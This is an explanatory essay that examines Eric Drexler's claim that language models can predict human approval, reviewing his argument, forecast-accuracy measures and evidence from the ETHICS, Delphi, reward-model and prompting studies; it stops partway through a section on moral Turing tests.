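# Language models as evidence that machines can predict human approval

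## Drexler's 2019 claim and how to test it

An approval judgment is a person's verdict on whether an action, event or piece of work is acceptable or good. Many such judgments appear in writing, including court rulings, restaurant reviews, advice columns and novels. An approval model is any system that predicts how people would judge an action or a work from a description of it. Approval models interest researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, because nobody has managed to list in advance everything such a system should avoid. Good predictions of people's reactions might substitute for that list.

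Eric Drexler, an engineer first known for his writing on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that machine learning could use the written and filmed record of human life to build broad models of human approval. In 2023 he concluded that the language models that had since appeared, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, already provided such models. This claim can largely be tested, since anyone can describe something to a language model, ask it to predict whether people would approve, and then ask people. It is less clear what a close match would prove, because that depends on exactly what Drexler claimed.

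### The claim

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a growing stock of services, each of which performs a bounded task. Writers on the risks of advanced AI had tended instead to picture a single agent with its own goals, far cleverer than any person, which people would somehow have to control. Drexler's standard example of a service was translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks does better the more it knows about chemistry, history and human psychology, but it still only turns text in one language into text in another. In section 22 he applied the same pattern to approval. A system takes a description and predicts human reactions, and it doesn't need to have goals or act on the world to do so.

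According to Drexler, the training material already existed. He listed news, tweets, history, fiction and science fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, films, security camera footage, legal codes, court records and works of moral philosophy, which together reflect millions of person-years of actions and human responses to them. The mixture matters because these sources cover different kinds of actions. Court records hold verdicts on serious wrongs, usually with reasons. Advice columns cover minor ones, such as failing to return borrowed things. Fiction supplies reactions to things that have never happened, and Drexler explicitly included imagined actions and events.

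Drexler also proposed filling gaps in the existing record with an online system that would challenge the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases. Each case where the model's forecast was wrong would become new training material. Unlike an archive of old newspapers, the contest would collect examples where the model was weakest.

Drexler credited the idea to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Russell had said that machines would learn what people value by reading as well as by watching, because almost everything in the written record "is about people doing things, and other people having opinions about it." The remark dates from August 2016, when Jeffrey Norris covered the opening of Russell's new research centre for Berkeley News. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible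 Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records the article.

The "watching" half of the remark refers to inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and learns which behaviour raises it. The inverse method starts from somebody's behaviour and infers what score it seems to be raising. Russell gave an example in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy should learn that people value coffee in the morning. He also pointed to books, films and the web as evidence, since they record both what people do and what others think of it, "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why."

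Written reactions are a better source of evidence about approval than behaviour is. In an essay for Edge, Russell conceded that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, which makes their conduct an unreliable guide to their values. A man who smokes forty cigarettes a day may disapprove of smoking and say so in letters to his children, but someone who only watched him would learn just that he smokes. People also flatter, pose and lie in writing, but they at least state a judgment there, whereas an observer has to infer one from behaviour.

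Drexler's goal was also narrower than Russell's. Russell wanted machines to learn human values in order to act on them, whereas Drexler asked for forecasts of what people would say about a case. Those forecasts can be checked even if philosophers never agree on what values are.

Drexler narrowed the claim again in sections 22 and 23, both of which distinguish predicting an event from predicting whether people would approve of it. Suppose a system plans to drain a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes, and the drained land will catch fire two summers later. An approval model given the description "drain the marsh to get rid of the mosquitoes" may correctly predict that the neighbours will be pleased. Any error lies in the description, which omits the fire because nobody foresaw it. Drexler accepted that such a model may miss a plan's unintended effects and still be a sound judge of the intended ones.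 He thought such a model was worth having because some of the plans that worry people are plainly bad as described. For example, a model needs no knowledge of hydrology to predict that people would disapprove of a plan to "drain the marsh and drown the residents who object".

The distinction makes the claim much easier to test, since an experimenter can give the model and people the same description and compare the model's forecast with people's answers. It also leaves much of the task to the person or system that writes the description.

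### The limits he set

In Section 22, "Machine learning can develop predictive models of human approval", Drexler made a more modest claim than the title suggests. He described models that would be limited yet broad and would supply common-sense defaults and constraints. He expected both the quality of judgment needed and the difficulty of building a good enough model to vary by task.

One reason was that people differ. A model for general use would have to represent the diversity of their preferences, and Drexler added that people also approve and disapprove of one another's preferences. For example, a vegetarian may object to a neighbour's barbecue, and the neighbour may disapprove of that objection. Russell had discussed the same problem with Quanta Magazine. He called differences in human values an intrinsic problem and suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where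 values conflict, but admitted that this could be difficult.

The scope of the task was another reason. Drexler wrote that the criteria for approval may be relatively straightforward for self-driving cars, but may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. The contrast is plausible, because nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and avoid pedestrians, and the same situations recur millions of times. A proposal to redesign a country's pension system affects people with conflicting interests over decades, and many of them would change their minds if they learned more. Drexler granted that the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return for these broader tasks. He claimed only that approval models could soften some of them, such as perverse instantiation, where a system follows the letter of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. In Russell's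 example, a household robot puts the cat in the oven because it has hungry children to feed and the fridge is empty.

In section 23.9, Drexler proposed that a system should ask a human when it is unsure whether people would approve of an action but expects them to care about it. He argued that an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern, meaning a model of whether people care about the matter at all. For example, a system that plans a town's drainage may be unable to tell whether residents would accept moving a small cemetery in return for a new park, but it can be nearly certain that they would have feelings about it, so it should ask. It may be just as uncertain which of two grey pipes they would prefer, but hardly anyone cares, so it can pick one itself. This rule spares people most of the questions, and Drexler noted that a system could spare them more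 by learning from advice pooled across many users.

In his essay for Edge, Russell makes a more cautious proposal. A risk-averse machine that starts with very broad assumptions about what human values might be ought to talk with people at length and explore their literature and history before it takes any serious action. Both proposals work only if the system's confidence drops when its forecasts are unreliable, which accuracy alone does not guarantee. A model that is right nine times in ten, but just as confident when it is wrong, would never trigger the request for advice.

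### "This has happened"

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, he went through the report section by section and added comments. He admitted that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems for specialised services, but a single kind of system was doing translation, conversation, medical question answering and programming. But his comment on section 22 begins, "This has happened." He wrote that language models provide models of human approval, which people can improve and apply. A system that at least tries to serve people could consult such a model and learn that it is unacceptable to turn everything into paperclips or to make people happy through forced brain surgery. He added that most AI nightmares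 involve felonies, so consulting the law might also be useful.

The comment is only a few sentences long and gives examples rather than measurements. The examples are also easy. Hardly anybody approves of forced brain surgery, and a short list of prohibited acts would cover it without any machine learning. An approval model is useful mainly for acts that such a list would miss, such as those that are somewhat rude, wrong unless there was a good reason, or admirable to some people and offensive to others. The paperclip example doesn't show that language models could predict approval in these harder cases by 2023.

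### The argument in five premises

The numbered steps below are a reconstruction of Drexler's argument. He did not set it out this way, but each premise has a basis in what he wrote.

1. The records are abundant and informative. What people have written and filmed contains enough evidence of what they approve and disapprove of.
2. A learning system can extract forecasts of approval from those records.
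3. The forecasts hold across different kinds of judgment and different kinds of people.
4. The forecasts hold for cases unlike those in the records.
5. The forecasts can guide or restrain the behaviour of AI systems.

A successful forecast supports the first two premises together, because a system cannot extract what the records do not contain. A failure is harder to interpret. The records may lack the evidence, since people seldom write down their opinion of things that everyone finds unremarkable, and some groups of people have written far less than others. Or the system may have made poor use of the evidence, in which case a better system trained on the same records would succeed. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing several systems to see whether the errors shrink as the systems improve.

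Breadth needs to be tested separately because success in forecasting one kind of approval is weak evidence of success with another. Approval, in the sense used here, includes judgments about whether a lie to a dying friend is wrong, whether it is all right to eat a sandwich in a job interview and whether a short story is any good. Forecasts also need to be tested on different groups of people. If researchers compare them only with the answers of American volunteers on a survey site, a close match doesn't show that the system can forecast other people's answers.

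Testing the premise about unfamiliar cases requires separating skill from memory. A language model may have seen a famous moral dilemma hundreds of times during training, together with the published percentages of people who chose each option. A correct forecast for that dilemma is then no better evidence of skill than a correct answer from a student who has already seen the exam. Unfamiliar cases matter most for safety, because a very capable system might propose plans of a kind that nobody has tried or written about. Drexler's contest to fool the model was aimed at weakness on such cases, which implies that he expected the archive alone would not be enough.

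The last premise differs from the other four, which concern prediction. Someone could accept those four and still deny that AI systems will behave any better as a result. Drexler had several uses in mind for a predictor. It could check the intended consequences of an agent's plan before the agent acts. It could also supply priors, or reasonable starting assumptions about what a user would want by default, which the user can then correct. He also connected it with two existing proposals. Stuart Armstrong had suggested building AI systems that keep their side effects small, which requires some account of which effects people consider significant, and a model of approval implies one. Paul Christiano had suggested agents that choose the actions their overseer would approve of. A general approval model would help those agents interpret the overseer's few explicit judgments in new situations.

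Drexler (2018) argued for this premise more bluntly in an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He said that in many of the classic disaster stories a powerful AI system does something blatantly undesirable, and he recalled that Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, on hearing the proposal, had said these stories assume "superintelligence without common sense". That assumption looks odd if any system planning an action has access to forecasts of human reactions. But a system with access to the forecasts might not consult them or comply with them, and researchers still dispute how reassuring accurate prediction should be.

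How accurate the forecasts must be depends on their use. A system that rejects plans nearly everyone would find appalling has to be reliable at the bottom of the approval scale, but can be less accurate elsewhere. Choosing between two decent plans requires fine distinctions in the middle of the scale, where people also disagree most. Language models may therefore predict approval well enough for one purpose but not another, so the evidence has to be quantitative.

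### What a language model is, and what it might forecast

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Repeating this over a large part of the internet and many books produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually then train the model further on human feedback about its answers.

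The basic training procedure is not designed to predict approval, so any skill at doing so is a by-product. Suppose a story describes a man who empties his mother's bank account and is found out by his neighbours. A model can give high probability to the words that follow only if its parameters reflect what neighbours tend to say about such things. An experimenter can then use that skill directly by describing the act, asking the model how people would rate it on a given scale, and treating the answer as the forecast.

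"How people would rate it" is ambiguous, however, and there are at least three things that the forecast could aim at.

A system that predicts human approval could try to predict one person's verdict. An assistant that books travel for a client should predict what that client will accept, using the average traveller's opinion only as a starting point. Individual verdicts are hard to predict, partly because the system may know little about the person and because people give different answers on different days.

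A test could have a model predict the average of many people's ratings of the same item. Much of what makes individuals unpredictable cancels out in an average, so averages are easier to predict than individual ratings, and a high score on them is less impressive.

A forecast could instead target the distribution of judgments, meaning how many people give each answer. For example, a hundred people might rate two acts on a scale from −4 (entirely unacceptable) to +4 (entirely acceptable). All of them rate the first act 0, while fifty rate the second −4 and fifty rate it +4. Both acts average 0, so a forecast of 0 predicts both averages perfectly, but it misses every person's rating of the second act by four points. A system that planned to carry out the second act and knew only its average rating would expect indifference, even though half the people find the act entirely unacceptable.

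Drexler's proposal requires predicting the distribution of opinion, at least roughly. The predictor he described in 2018 takes a situation or an action and forecasts whether people care about it and, if they do, whether they widely agree that it is bad, widely agree that it is good, or have strongly mixed opinions. The 2019 report likewise refers to models of approval, disapproval and disagreement. Evidence about averages alone therefore tests only part of his claim.

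### Two measures of a good forecast

Researchers who compare forecasts with average ratings usually report one of two measures, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

The correlation, written r, measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the human ratings. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the forecasts plotted against the ratings lie on a straight rising line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The formula for r is a fraction. Its numerator is the sum of the products of each forecast's difference from the average forecast and the matching rating's difference from the average rating. Its denominator is the square root of the product of two sums, one of the squared forecast differences and one of the squared rating differences. The square of r is the share of the variance in the ratings that a straight-line relation with the forecasts accounts for.

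The mean absolute error, or MAE, is simpler. It is the average size of the gap between forecast and rating, whether the forecast is too high or too low. It is measured in points on the rating scale, so an MAE of 1 means that forecasts miss by one point on average.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Five acts have average human ratings on the scale from −4 to +4, and a model has forecast each rating.

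| Act | Human mean | Forecast | Error | Rescaled forecast | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −4 | 1.0 | −2.75 | 0.25 |
| B | −2 | −3.5 | 1.5 | −2.41 | 0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| D | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.61 | 0.39 |
| Average | | | 1.1 | | 0.32 |

The products of the distances add up to 38, and the squared distances add up to 26 for the ratings and 56.7 for the forecasts. Dividing 38 by the square root of 26 × 56.7 gives an r of about 0.99, which is nearly perfect. The forecasts also put the five acts in the right order, but their MAE is 1.1 points. They are too low for every bad act and too high for every good one. This exaggeration barely lowers r, because stretching a set of forecasts evenly, or shifting them all by the same amount, doesn't change the correlation. A model whose forecasts were always two points above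 the human ratings would have an r of 1 and an MAE of 2 points.

The exaggeration is harmless if a system only has to pick the most acceptable of the five acts, but it can cause mistakes if the system follows a rule with a fixed threshold. If the rule is to go ahead without asking whenever the forecast is above 3, the system will go ahead with act D, which people rated only 2. If the rule is to refuse anything below −3, it will refuse act B, which people rated −2. Fixed thresholds are the obvious way to turn forecasts into the kind of constraints Drexler wanted, so the size of the errors matters for his purposes.

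Errors of this type are systematic. They distort forecasts in the same way across many items or many models, so averaging does not remove them. If ten models all exaggerate, the mean of their forecasts will be exaggerated too. Other methods, such as rescaling, can correct these errors if they are regular enough. The rescaled column in the table comes from fitting a straight line to the five pairs of numbers by least squares, the standard method of minimising squared errors. This multiplies each forecast by about 0.67 and subtracts about 0.07. The MAE falls from 1.1 to about 0.32, while r stays at 0.99.

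The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the line was fitted to the same five acts used to score it in the table. A fair test would fit the line to some acts and score it on others. More importantly, the correction needs human ratings of the right kind of act. A line that corrects a model's exaggeration about theft may not improve its forecasts about table manners, and no line can be fitted for a kind of act that nobody has rated. Stretching and shifting the forecasts also cannot correct a wrong order, so if the model had placed act B above act D, B would have stayed above D.

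The MAE can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the five human averages had been 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75 and 3, and a model had answered 2.5 every time. Its MAE would be 0.3, slightly better than the corrected forecasts in the table, even though it rated every act the same. Correlation would reveal this problem because it is undefined when the forecasts never vary. A study that reports a small MAE should therefore also report the spread of the human ratings.

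Human averages also contain error because they come from a limited number of people. If individual ratings of an act have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is substantial disagreement on this scale, the mean of 25 raters will typically differ from the population mean by around 0.3 points. Even perfect predictions of the population mean would therefore have an MAE of about 0.3 when compared with the averages from such a panel. With 100 raters per act, the MAE would be about 0.16.

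## How language models learn what people approve of

A language model can pick up what people approve of while it learns to predict text. Developers can also train a model on judgments they paid people to make, or on people's choices between two outputs. A general model may need no special training, because a user can ask it to predict whether people will approve of something. These methods use different evidence and produce different kinds of answers.

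| Route | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Ordinary text up to some point | The word that actually came next | A probability for every possible next word |
| Labelled judgments | A description of an act | The label that people gave it | A label such as "wrong" or "okay" |
| Comparisons | A request and two answers | Which answer a person preferred | A score for each answer |
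| Prompting | A description, a question and perhaps some examples | None | A forecast in words or numbers |

Drexler's argument leans mainly on records that already exist, so it matters how much of the skill text prediction supplies by itself.

### Text prediction

Suppose a court ruling explains that a tenant left a flat clean and that the landlord kept the deposit anyway. It continues, "The court orders the landlord to". During training, the model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that word is "return", the penalty is 0.22 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.8 and 2.3 for a model that gave it 0.1. "Repair" and "leave" would also be grammatical, so the model has to rely on the facts of the case. Complaints and letters to advice columns also often describe the conduct first and the reaction afterwards.

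The model learns to predict the next words of a particular writer, who may not share the general view. A swindler's memoir might describe the same kept deposit with pride, and a model that predicted disapproval there would incur a higher penalty. Training on text prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking whose judgment the text expresses. This suits Drexler, who wanted models that represent disagreement. But it also means that the output of a base model, which has had no training beyond text prediction, doesn't reflect a single opinion, so users have to specify whose reaction they want.

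Researchers can look for this processing without asking the model anything, by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Patterns in those numbers may match moral categories. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that early work of this kind, by Schramowski and colleagues (2022), showed that models organise moral judgments internally in ways consistent with human perceptions of right and wrong.

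Yu and colleagues examined seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with seven versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they fed a model about 200 short scenarios, averaged the resulting activations and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of mere convention. The difference defines a direction in the space of activations. They then fed the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without the labels, and measured how far each post's activations lay along that direction.

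All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, though some only faintly. The separation between posts about a foundation and the baseline ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect in the typical base model and loyalty the hardest. The researchers report an AUC above 0.55 in every case, which means that a randomly chosen post about the foundation had more than a 55% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen other post. Guessing would give 50%, so the weakest signals may have been little better than guessing, even though each result comes from the layer where the separation was largest.

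To check whether the patterns they had found affected what the models did, the researchers added a multiple of each direction to the activations while each model answered a standard questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. The researchers also split the activations of some models into narrower features. In one Llama model, the features linked to care formed separate clusters for physical suffering and emotional distress.

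These experiments support the premise that a system can extract moral information from text alone. They don't show that it has learned what people approve of, because a post about loyalty could lie far along the loyalty direction whether it praises a friend or condemns one. To test whether a model can predict approval, researchers need descriptions of acts paired with people's judgments of them.

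### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early large test of this kind, with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. In the commonsense morality part, a narrator describes something they did, and the model predicts whether they clearly should not have done it. In the justice part, the model predicts whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, and in the deontology part, whether an excuse or a stated duty is reasonable. In the virtue part, it predicts whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour. In the utilitarianism part, it predicts which of two situations a typical person would find more pleasant.

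The researchers hired online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain to write most of the scenarios. Many came in near-identical versions with different verdicts, so that a model couldn't succeed by spotting suspicious words. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded any scenarios with low agreement. They took the longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

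The researchers trained several language models on the development portion of the data and tested them on the rest. They also built a harder test by removing examples that models could get right from superficial cues. They did not train GPT-3, a much larger model, on the dataset, and gave it only a few examples in its prompt.

| Model | Commonsense | Commonsense, hard | Average of five parts | Average, hard |
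|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3, a few examples | 73.3% | 66.0% | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 47.9% |

The averages understate how many individual questions the models answered correctly, because three of the parts give a model credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 59.9% on justice, where each group has four questions. If its errors were independent, it would have answered about 88% of individual questions correctly, since 0.88 to the fourth power is 0.60.

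Training on labels raised scores on the ordinary test, but on the hard commonsense questions GPT-3 beat every model trained on thousands of labelled examples. The trained models had apparently learned some patterns specific to the dataset along with the judgments. Indian annotators, a comparison group from another culture, agreed with the commonsense labels 93.9% of the time, and RoBERTa-large came within a few points of that on the ordinary test. But the researchers had removed everything controversial, so the test measures whether models can predict judgments that nearly everybody shares.

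Even within that limit, the models made odd errors. RoBERTa-large, trained to score how pleasant a situation is, gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The last error matters because Drexler wanted an approval model that would reliably reject the worst outcomes.

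Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish disputed stories from clear ones, using about 1,000 stories that had split the Reddit voters. They used a model's uncertainty about its answer to predict disagreement. On the AUC measure, where 50% is chance, BERT-large reached 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%. A system that used these models to decide when to ask a human, as Drexler proposed, would often have asked about the wrong cases.

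### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took the labelled approach much further. A user types an act into Delphi, their system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and it returns a short judgment such as "It's rude". The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers. The researchers assembled it from four existing datasets and used templates to convert the entries into questions and answers. Social Chemistry, which covers everyday situations, supplied about 1.5 million judgments, Moral Stories 144,000, Social Bias Frames 28,000 and ETHICS 21,000. The researchers started with UNICORN, a version of the 11-billion-parameter text-prediction model T5 that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They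 then trained it on the Norm Bank.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the examples held back from training. Delphi also handled added context fairly well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test such changes, its judgment always shifted in the same direction as people's. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also counted the size of the shift.

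*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi preprint, objects that many of the judgments in the Norm Bank are not moral ones. It cites Delphi's verdict that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is medical advice. The objection matters less for Drexler, whose idea of approval extends well beyond morality. But friends who think drinking the milk is a bad idea may not disapprove of the person who drinks it, and a single label covers both reactions. The response also questions whether anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Without such a sample, the 92.8% figure describes Delphi's accuracy on the situations that crowdworkers and the Norm Bank's designers happened to think of.

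Jiang and colleagues describe those crowdworkers as primarily educated, white and American, and Delphi's answers reflect the group's limits. For example, Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India "normal", though many people there consider it unclean. Other errors have no obvious cultural source. The magazine Nautilus noted that Delphi labeled "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

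To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 combinations, most often for poor and homeless people. When they changed "have" to "should have", the rate fell to 0.2%. In many of the errors, Delphi may therefore have been describing how the world treats poor people rather than predicting what people approve of, and small changes in wording can switch a model between the two.

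The public demonstration also came close to testing Drexler's contest to "fool the AI". The researchers selected queries that Delphi had judged badly, many of them about social justice, paid people to judge them, and trained a new version on the results. The error rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% with the "should" wording. Collecting the model's mistakes therefore helped, although the researchers had set out to improve its answers to this kind of question.

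### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two things than to rate one, and most of the human feedback that shapes chatbots began as such choices. In a footnote to his 2019 report, Drexler cited *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, as evidence that predictive models of an observer's approval could help a system learn difficult tasks. People in that study chose between pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, and the system learned from their choices to do a backflip. Chatbot developers later applied the same method to text.

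*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model produces two answers to a request, and a person indicates which is better. Many such choices train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a forecast of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A two-point gap gives 88%, and a three-point gap gives 95%.

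The training penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which widens the gap if the person chose A and narrows or reverses it if they chose B. The adjustment is stronger when the model gave the actual choice a lower probability, because the slope of the loss equals the probability that the model gave to the other option, which is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B.

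A reward model therefore learns how consistently people prefer one answer, which may differ from how much they prefer it. If 73 people in 100 choose A over B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A's score is only about 1 higher than B's, however strongly the people on each side felt. If all 100 choose A because its spelling is slightly better, training keeps widening the gap between the scores, even though none of them thinks B is bad.

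The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the formula can rank two answers without indicating whether either is acceptable, even if both are appalling plans. Drexler's constraints need a threshold of acceptability, which developers would have to get from another kind of judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their pleasantness scores with the same loss, so the 15.2 that RoBERTa-large gave to winning $100,000 is meaningful only relative to the model's other scores.

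Developers usually use the reward model's scores, which predict approval, to train the language model itself, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this makes the language model much more likely to produce answers people prefer. Learning to produce such answers may also improve the language model's own forecasts of approval, since someone who is good at pleasing an audience often understands its tastes. But feedback training doesn't test those forecasts, so any improvement in them is a side effect.

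### Asking a general model

Prompting relies on what the model learned in earlier training. A base model asked directly for a rating may continue the text of the question instead of answering it. *From Tokens To Agents* compares a small base model, which continues an instruction as if it were part of a document, with a version trained to follow instructions, which responds to it. One remedy is to give the base model a few acts with their ratings, then a new act, so that a rating is the natural continuation.

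Another way to get a rating from a model is to use the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "−3", 0.3 to "−2" and 0.1 to "−1". The expected rating is 0.6 × −3 + 0.3 × −2 + 0.1 × −1, or −2.5. Yu and colleagues scored their questionnaires this way for both base and trained models.

The prompt can affect a language model's score more than the choice of model does. On the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with examples. They tried up to 30 examples, which is far too few to teach a model the norms of American life. The examples mostly show what kind of answer the test expects, such as whether a harmless act counts as "good" or merely "okay".

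The later models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that large-scale training and general alignment do not give models the full ability to predict moral judgments, and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Delphi had trained on more than a million answers in the test's format, while GPT-4 had no examples to show it the format. GPT-3 with examples also scored higher than GPT-4 without them. A fairer test would give GPT-4 the same examples, or score both Delphi and GPT-4 on judgments from a source that neither had trained on. Even a fairer test would only measure whether the verdicts match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) argues from a benchmark derived from ETHICS that models and people can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

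### How much comes from reading

The results so far suggest that language models learn most of what they know about human approval from reading, and that human labels mainly make this knowledge easier to use. None of these results directly measures how much each contributes.

In the ETHICS results, RoBERTa-large averaged 68.0% against BERT-large's 56.1%, and 44.1% against 27.7% on the hard test. The two models have nearly the same architecture and trained on the same moral labels, but RoBERTa-large had first learned from roughly ten times as much text. RoBERTa also used an improved training procedure, so the extra text may not explain the whole difference. More text was not enough by itself. The word-averaging system, which ignores word order, used word representations drawn from 840 billion words and word fragments, against about 3 billion for BERT, and still did far worse. It could not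 extract information from its text that better systems extracted from less.

With 0.1% of its training examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy. The full set raised that only to 93.2% in this experiment. So few examples can't cover everyday morality, so this model too must have learned most of what it needed beforehand. Some of that knowledge may have come from UNICORN's common-sense questions, which people had also written for the purpose, but those were not collections of moral verdicts.

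The cleanest way to separate what a model learns from reading text from what it learns from human feedback is to test the same model before and after developers train it on that feedback. Such comparisons are scarce, partly because reliable evaluation requires models that follow instructions consistently. For this reason, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared only versions of the open model OLMo that had already received further training. It found that the type of further training, together with model size, was associated with how far a model's answers about what people should do differed from its answers about what they would do. Because the study did not test OLMo before further training, it cannot show how well the model could answer either kind of question at that stage.

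Yu and colleagues compared matched pairs of models, each a base model and its version after later training. All five moral foundations were already detectable in the base models, so the later training cannot have created them. Its effects varied by model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, care became easier to distinguish, as its separation rose by 0.35 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became harder to distinguish, while in the large Llama model their separation changed little. Both Llama models became more consistent across their layers. In the smaller one, the share of layers where a moral direction pointed the wrong way fell from 33% to 4%.

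The later training in these pairs included example conversations as well as human feedback. The measurements concern the models' internal categories, and a model could separate care from loyalty more sharply without predicting people's judgments any better. A direct test would give both versions of a model the same examples, calculate each version's expected ratings from its probabilities, and compare how closely they match new human ratings, using correlation and mean absolute error.

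The human ratings would have to be new because recent base models are no longer a clean test of what a model can learn from ordinary human writing. The ETHICS dataset has been public since 2020, so text scraped from the web since then may include its labels. That text may also include moral advice from chatbots that had already learned from human feedback.

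## Predicting approval, giving a verdict and winning approval

Researchers can use new human ratings to test Drexler's claim only if they have asked the model to predict those ratings, and in many studies they ask it for something else. For example, a man might write that he threw out his flatmate's sourdough starter because it smelled, and that she hasn't spoken to him since. Researchers could use his story in three ways.

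They could ask a model how many people out of a hundred would say he was in the wrong. An answer of 80 is a forecast. They could instead ask it whether he was in the wrong. An answer such as "Yes, you should have asked her first" is a verdict, which may or may not match what most people think. Or they could show the model's reply to readers, or to the man himself, and ask how good it is. These people are judging the reply rather than what he did to the starter, and a kind, well-organised reply may please them whichever side it takes.

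Drexler's claim is about predicting approval. Giving verdicts and winning approval are somewhat relevant to it, because a model that regularly gives popular verdicts must contain some information about what is popular. But a model's own verdict can differ from its prediction of what people will approve of, as a person's can. A newspaper columnist may think a man did nothing wrong and know that most readers will disagree.

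### Moral Turing tests

A computer passes the ordinary Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version and a comparative one, in which judges decide whose answers are morally better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They took ten acts, ranging from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and collected two short explanations of why each was or wasn't wrong, one by a university student and one by GPT-4. A representative sample of US adults (299 according to the abstract, 286 in the analysis) compared each pair on ten qualities without knowing that a computer had written any of the passages.

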